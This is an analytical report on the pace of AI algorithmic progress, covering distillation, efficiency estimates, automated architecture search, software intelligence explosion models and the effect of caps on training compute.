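Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while a teacher can provide a probability for every possible token, so the student learns more from each example. A teacher can also write new training text, called synthetic data. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute.

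That is a 33-fold saving, but it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer trains a teacher only to make one student, the total is 103% of the teacher's compute, so distillation saves nothing. With ten students, the total compute per student falls to 13% of the teacher's. Distillation is therefore most useful to developers who already have a large model or can get outputs from someone else's.

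Distillation also does little to advance the most capable models. Epoch AI points out that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can help reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but it doesn't give the developer a better model for 10²⁵ FLOP. However, a student can do better than its teacher's quick answers. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes mentions distillation from longer thinking to shorter. A model that solves a problem only after a long chain of reasoning can teach a student of the same size to answer sooner. The improvement still takes compute, because the teacher has to generate the reasoning and many of its attempts may fail.

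### Lower precision and busier chips

Developers can also do the same arithmetic in less time. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data that a processor has to move, and many chips can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. Rounding errors can disrupt training, however, as may have happened when the Apertus team tried 8-bit numbers. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention with fewer memory reads and writes. According to Byrnes, it made some training set-ups three times faster. Neither method reduces the FLOP count, so a compute multiplier includes none of the gain, even though the developer pays less.

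These gains have limits. Chip utilisation, the share of a processor's maximum speed that a program achieves, can't exceed 100%. Training Apertus 70B took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours, or roughly 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on each GPU. The maximum for that type of GPU is about 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision, so perfect utilisation would have made training about three times faster. Precision can't go below 1 bit per number, so lowering it from 16 bits can reduce memory use at most 16-fold. Byrnes guesses that work of this kind could make a careless first version 20 times faster, and that a speedup of about 3 times would still be possible many months later, but doesn't think the gains can keep multiplying year after year.

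### How fast is software improving?

Estimates of yearly progress combine all these sources with architecture, and they differ in what they measure. Ho's own best guess, written for Epoch AI, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This covers both pretraining and post-training. Ho is uneasy about where so large a gain could come from. At this rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale are the most likely explanations.

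Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) estimates how quickly the training compute that later developers need to reach an existing level of ability falls. For each level of a combined benchmark score, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training compute. One way of averaging the lines gives a 60-fold fall each year, and the median gives 16-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

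This method is very sensitive to individual models. At one score level, the line implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The gap surely reflects differences between the two companies more than a month of progress. Scher's estimate also counts reasoning models as more efficient without accounting for their longer answers, and includes student models that learned from a larger model. Both choices are legitimate in a study of catching up, but they make the rate a poor guide to how fast the best models are improving.

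Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of using a model. They multiplied the number of tokens each model needed for a benchmark by the price per token, so longer reasoning raised the cost. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition on prices, they looked separately at open models, which any company can offer. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms reduced the price about 3-fold a year. Byrnes attributes most of that reduction to distillation from large models that keep improving.

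| Estimate | What falls | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a given loss | About 3-fold |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training compute for a given capability | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Scher, 2023–2025 | Least training compute used to match a given score | 16- to 60-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2024–2025 | Price of running a model at a given score | 5- to 10-fold, about 3-fold from algorithms |

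If training efficiency kept improving 3-fold a year, many smaller gains could together match the transformer's estimated 352-fold effect in a little over five years. At 10-fold a year, this would take about two and a half years. But these rates include past architectural changes and may include the transformer's growing advantage over older designs, so they can't show that progress would continue at the same speed without new architectures.

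### Amodei's compute multipliers

In the 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei describes an innovation with a compute multiplier of 2 as one that lets a company get the same coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says a 2020 paper from his team put progress at about 1.68-fold a year, and he guesses that the rate has since risen to about 4-fold.

Byrnes takes this to imply an improvement of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, far more than the known changes can explain. But the quotation is also consistent with a smaller total. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68 in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the total for those five years would be only about 120-fold. Byrnes considered a similar reading and rejected it as too generous to Amodei.

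The charge of double counting is more convincing. Besides the company that buys more chips and then restores their utilisation, Byrnes describes one that buys chips designed for lower precision. Its engineers adapt the training program to use them, and costs fall 1.3-fold. The company may see this as better software while outsiders count it as better hardware, so multiplying the two figures would count the gain twice. Amodei's own words suggest some overlap. He notes that the 1.68 left out hardware and efficiency, which implies that the 4 includes them. If hardware improves by 30% a year, the figure Byrnes uses, removing that improvement would leave a rate of about 3.

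### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its November 2026 report estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate on Anthropic's combined benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers that figure very uncertain. Infobae adds that the doubling could be an overestimate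 because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

This shows that progress can accelerate without faster growth in compute, but not whether a new architecture was involved, because AI-assisted researchers could have found a better design, better data or better training methods. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw figures on the efficiency of pretraining, reinforcement learning, data and chip use, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap. As long as the leading companies also keep their architectures secret, outsiders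 can't tell how much of the improvement comes from design.

An earlier acceleration is more informative. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on Epoch's index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. In the 2025 passage, Amodei wrote that all current models used the basic transformer architecture. The rate of progress therefore seems to have nearly doubled without a replacement for the transformer, although the timing alone doesn't prove that reasoning training was the cause.

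### Does architecture have a ceiling too?

Pretraining is also limited by the amount of available text. Under Chinchilla scaling, ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as much text. A model like Apertus would then need about 47 trillion tokens, and another tenfold increase in compute would raise that to 150 trillion. Ho and Berg note that some of the larger training runs implied by their estimates may be impossible for this reason. Stricter filtering makes the shortage worse, though it may make training more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues cite researchers who claimed a 10-fold efficiency gain for their own filtered dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Developers can use more compute to make up for missing text, either by generating synthetic data or by using the regularisation and ensembles that reduced data needs by up to 12.9-fold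 in small experiments.

Individual architectural ideas have equally firm limits. DeepSeek-V3's mixture of experts should reduce computation by less than 18-fold, and more efficient attention can save very little on short texts. If Liu and Gore's theory is right, most new designs will also bring only constant-factor gains.

Nobody knows the limit on efficiency gains from architecture as a whole, and the comparison with the brain is too uncertain to establish it. The case for architecture depends partly on the possibility that an undiscovered design would not share the limits of known ones. Undiscovered training methods might also go beyond current limits. A 2020 list of known ways to improve efficiency would probably have left out reasoning training, which produced one of the largest gains of the next five years.

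## How would a better architecture be found, and does the search need more compute?

Inventing a better architecture can take very little compute. One modern GPU could repeat the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper in little more than a day. Recognising that an architecture is better may take a great deal of compute, because an advantage that grows with scale can look small, or even negative, in a test that uses little. AI systems now propose and test designs themselves, and so far they have found modest improvements to people's existing designs. How much they could improve architectures on existing hardware affects how quickly AI might improve itself and how well a limit on training runs would work.

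### Why a better design can look worse in small tests

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design with a steeper scaling curve may perform worse than an existing one at small scale. Suppose the old design has a scaling exponent of 0.10 and the new one 0.12, but at 10¹⁸ FLOP the new design has 10% more reducible loss. The old design can then match it with 39% of the compute, so most researchers would drop the new one. The two reach the same loss at about 10²⁰ FLOP. By 10²⁴ FLOP, the old design needs six times as much compute to match the new one.

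Rankings do change with scale. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search in 2019, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). Between two of the larger sizes, the loss of the Performer, whose attention takes time proportional to the text's length, fell only from 2.23 to 2.16, while the ordinary transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. The ordinary transformer improved fastest overall, although other designs beat it at particular sizes.

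Every design in that study used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of training steps, so some that fell behind may have needed different settings. The study still shows why developers distrust small tests. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is quoted by Epoch AI as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers usually guard against this by retesting the winners of small experiments at larger sizes. This removes false successes, but it also excludes any design that needs scale to do well, because such a design doesn't win the small experiments.

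### The transformer's head start

A new design also competes with a transformer that researchers have already tuned. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took many years to find the best way to scale transformers, and that another architecture might need as much work. If the method for scaling it contained an undiscovered mistake as large as the one the Chinchilla correction fixed, the architecture would look almost four times worse than it was.

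Chips and software favour the transformer too. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. As chips become more specialised, trying anything else becomes more expensive. Suppose a new architecture needs half as many FLOP as a transformer but keeps processors only 15% busy, compared with 40% for the transformer. Training it would take a third longer, despite a compute multiplier of 2.

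*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) names text diffusion as an approach that could lose out in this way, because developers may concentrate on transformers while the hardware suits that architecture. However, researchers can adapt a design to the chips, as they did when they changed recurrent layers so that a GPU could compute the updates in parallel.

### How much compute did past discoveries need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it. The models in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, on one machine with eight GPUs. Training Apertus 70B took almost 170,000 times as much. Nine of the innovations needed almost no total compute because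 they do the same calculation more efficiently, though testing them can require many GPUs at once.

About half of the 36 papers used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half used no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100 GPUs, released in 2022. This suggests that good ideas don't require a huge computer, but the estimates leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would use 10²⁴ FLOP.

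The finding is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' warning if recognizing an advance takes more compute than inventing it. The 2017 experiments showed that transformers translated better with less compute, but they could not have shown a saving of several hundred times at a scale nobody had yet reached. Epoch AI makes a similar point about reasoning training, which would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. Someone could have had the idea when GPT-2 was new, but a test would probably have failed.

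### Automated tuning and faster code

Altman suggested that AI models can now help find the transformer's successor, but most of their proven successes so far have been in making existing designs run faster or train slightly better.

Google's AlphaEvolve is an example. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator that scores each version. Language models then propose changes to the code, and the system keeps the best-scoring programs to build on in the next round, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Dubach writes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that AlphaEvolve made one piece of the code used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That piece must therefore have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

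Dubach also describes AutoResearch, a short program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It lets an agent change training code, run a five-minute experiment, check the result and try again. On code that Karpathy had already tuned heavily, the agent found about 20 improvements that carried over to larger models and cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by 11%. Such savings are useful, but they multiply training speed by only about 1.01 for AlphaEvolve and 1.12 for AutoResearch.

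### Automated searches for new designs

ASI-Arch goes further and uses language models to invent new layers. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started the search from DeltaNet, a recurrent design related to the layers in current hybrids. One agent proposes a design and writes its code, a second trains it, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The system tested 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, then about 150 of the best at 340 million, where 105 beat the existing designs. The team then trained five of them at 1.3 billion.

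The best of the five scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on average across 14 tests, while Mamba-2, a design by human researchers, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. Much of the best model's gain came on tests that had guided the search. On six tests that the system had not used, its lead over DeltaNet was only 0.25 points.

The original version of the paper compared the work to AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. A blog post, *asi arch does this hold up*, calls the system a useful but expensive simulator of a graduate student. One objection is that another language model's opinion of each design counts for a third of its score, so a persuasive description could earn points. That could have misdirected the search, but it doesn't explain the later test results. The post also criticises a claimed "scaling law" for discovery, in which the number of successful designs rises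 linearly with compute. The criticism is fair because repeated draws from a fixed pool of designs would also produce a straight line. About three-quarters of the first 1,773 designs beat DeltaNet, so the threshold was low.

According to the post, the winners are elaborate combinations of known parts, not a new insight. Xu and colleagues' own analysis partly supports this, since a language model traced 51.7% of the design ideas to human papers that the team had supplied. A successor, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), applies the same approach to training data and training algorithms as well as architecture.

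The newest search used fewer experiments and a much stronger model. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. The agents shared their results but kept private notes, and those with recent successes got more turns. Starting from Gated DeltaNet-2, the agents trained and evaluated 63 designs in 80 rounds.

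Their best design adds a second memory to Gated DeltaNet-2's table, which returns a different value for each key. The second memory is a single list of numbers that contributes the same information to every lookup. When the combined prediction is wrong, the design corrects the list first and then uses the table to fix the remaining error. One agent had tried starting with the table, which helped language modelling but hurt the other scores, and another agent reversed the order.

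| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million | New design, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Retrieval from long inputs | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The new design was better on all three measures at the larger size, with equal training compute. But retrieval, where its lead was largest at 150 million parameters, showed almost no lead at 1.3 billion. Two sizes are too few to measure a slope. Liu and colleagues compared the design only with other recurrent designs, so nobody knows whether it would beat a good transformer or hybrid.

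These searches face the same obstacles as human researchers. They pick designs by their results in small models, as the search behind the Evolved Transformer did. They also favor designs that suit existing hardware, a bias known as the hardware lottery. ASI-Arch stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet, and Liu and colleagues rejected any design whose training steps took more than 1.2 times as long as their baseline's. A design that needed different chips to run fast would be rejected before anyone learned how well it predicts text.

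More compute would help with the first problem. By the 6ND rule, training the 63 candidates took about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 20 times as much as the experiments in the transformer paper. Training each of them with 10²³ FLOP, enough to measure a small difference in slope, would take about as much compute as training Apertus 70B did.

### Can AI systems choose what to test?

As experiments become more expensive, choosing the right ones matters more. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating their search with some of its features removed. The full search's best design scored 1.04 on a combined measure of improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2. The best score was 0.76 when every agent got the same number of turns and 0.54 when the agents had no special backgrounds. Each figure comes from a single search, so chance could explain some of the difference.

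Models still seem worse than experienced researchers at judging an idea before anyone has tried it. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Other researchers would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Deciding which unproven architecture deserves a large training run takes similar judgement.

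Longer projects are harder still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars in computing credits. The original researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but gave them up within a day on the basis of poor or artificial data and never fundamentally changed course again. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, a researcher who gives up this early on an ambitious idea would miss a design that works only at large scale.

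Agents are doing more of the routine work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give them. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. They still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

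Who came up with the main ideas is more relevant to architecture. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that, according to one researcher, a main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI hasn't said whether any of these ideas concerned architecture.

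### The software intelligence explosion

If AI systems could do all AI research, each improvement might make them better at finding the next. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of this kind without any additional hardware. The models that economists and forecasters use to study it depend mainly on one number, the returns to research, r:

S = Rʳ

Here S is the efficiency of AI software and R is all the research done so far, both relative to a starting point. Doubling R multiplies S by 2ʳ. On a fixed set of chips, more efficient software means more or better AI researchers, so suppose that the research done each year is proportional to S. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next ones take this long:

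| Returns to research, r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 0.71 years | 0.50 years | 0.35 years |

If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until it meets a limit outside the model, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Those estimates assumed that software becomes about three times as efficient each year. With Ho's guess of ten times, and the same growth in research, r would roughly double.

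Scale-dependent gains, by contrast, make r lower than estimated, because some of the improvement attributed to research came from larger training runs. Suppose efficiency rose 16-fold (four doublings) while total research rose 8-fold (three doublings), so that r appears to be 4/3, or about 1.33. If two of the four efficiency doublings came from using the same algorithms at larger scale, research produced only the other two, and r is 2/3, or about 0.67, which implies a slowdown rather than an explosion.

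Forethought gives similar figures, from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold for a developer whose training runs kept growing, but only 155-fold, or about half as many doublings, for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. On this evidence, researchers who could not train larger models would make much slower progress, however many there were.

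Forethought also presents the opposite argument, that different algorithms may become useful at different scales, so a larger compute budget would give access to designs whose value nobody could have recognised before. If AI systems took over research when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, they might find many improvements that do nothing at 10²⁷ FLOP. Slow past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to future progress.

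Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers might also get around the bottleneck by finding a design with a much steeper curve, many constant gains, or better training data and tasks. Ho doubts that the first two are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already. The argument about data is stronger, because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Ho now considers an explosion less likely, but gives a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year.

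The search also needs compute for experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. But when its researchers were asked what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

### What would a cap on training runs achieve?

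Some proposals to slow the development of dangerous AI would limit the size of training runs. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the cap in just over four years, so the proposal would also restrict research into algorithms.

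A cap on training compute would last longer if past progress depended on scale. Forethought estimates that if compute were held fixed, the amount needed to train a given model would halve about every 13 months. At that rate, the same model would take around seven years to fit under the cap, and longer without another discovery like the transformer. Forethought concludes that there is less need to restrict research if training runs really stop growing.

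A new architecture could undo this. Suppose one matches the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP but has a scaling exponent of 0.15 instead of 0.10. A developer who used it at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a transformer trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. With the smaller improvement that Chen and colleagues measured, from 0.1113 to 0.1168, the developer could match a transformer trained with only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A design that learned from far less text would also weaken the cap. Training Apertus 70B took nearly seven times the capped amount of compute, but a model of the same size that needed a tenth of the text would be under the limit.

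The 10²⁴ FLOP cap would not stop anyone from finding such a design, since most of the innovations on Barnett's list required far less compute. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips won't do so in rival countries either. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits to have a larger effect, because researchers would find it harder to recognise scale-dependent gains and to benefit from them. Their argument applies best to gains that appear only above the cap.

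Forethought is more doubtful about plans that let training runs grow while holding algorithms back. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Larger runs make better designs easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss the difference.

### Who would benefit?

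Gundlach and colleagues point out that if the gains from better algorithms grow with scale, the largest developers benefit most from each discovery. They estimate that a developer who always trained at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained less from better algorithms than from better hardware. The original transformer was trained on eight GPUs, so a small laboratory can still invent an important design. But it may then depend on a larger company to test the design at full scale, and that company would also gain the most from it.

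The low-compute successor to language models that Byrnes predicts would change this. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, researchers could build and test new versions of it much faster than they can today, which is one reason Byrnes expects a sudden jump to superintelligence. In that case, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would offer little protection, and large developers would lose much of their advantage. Automated searches so far could not easily have found such a system because they looked only for better layers within language models.
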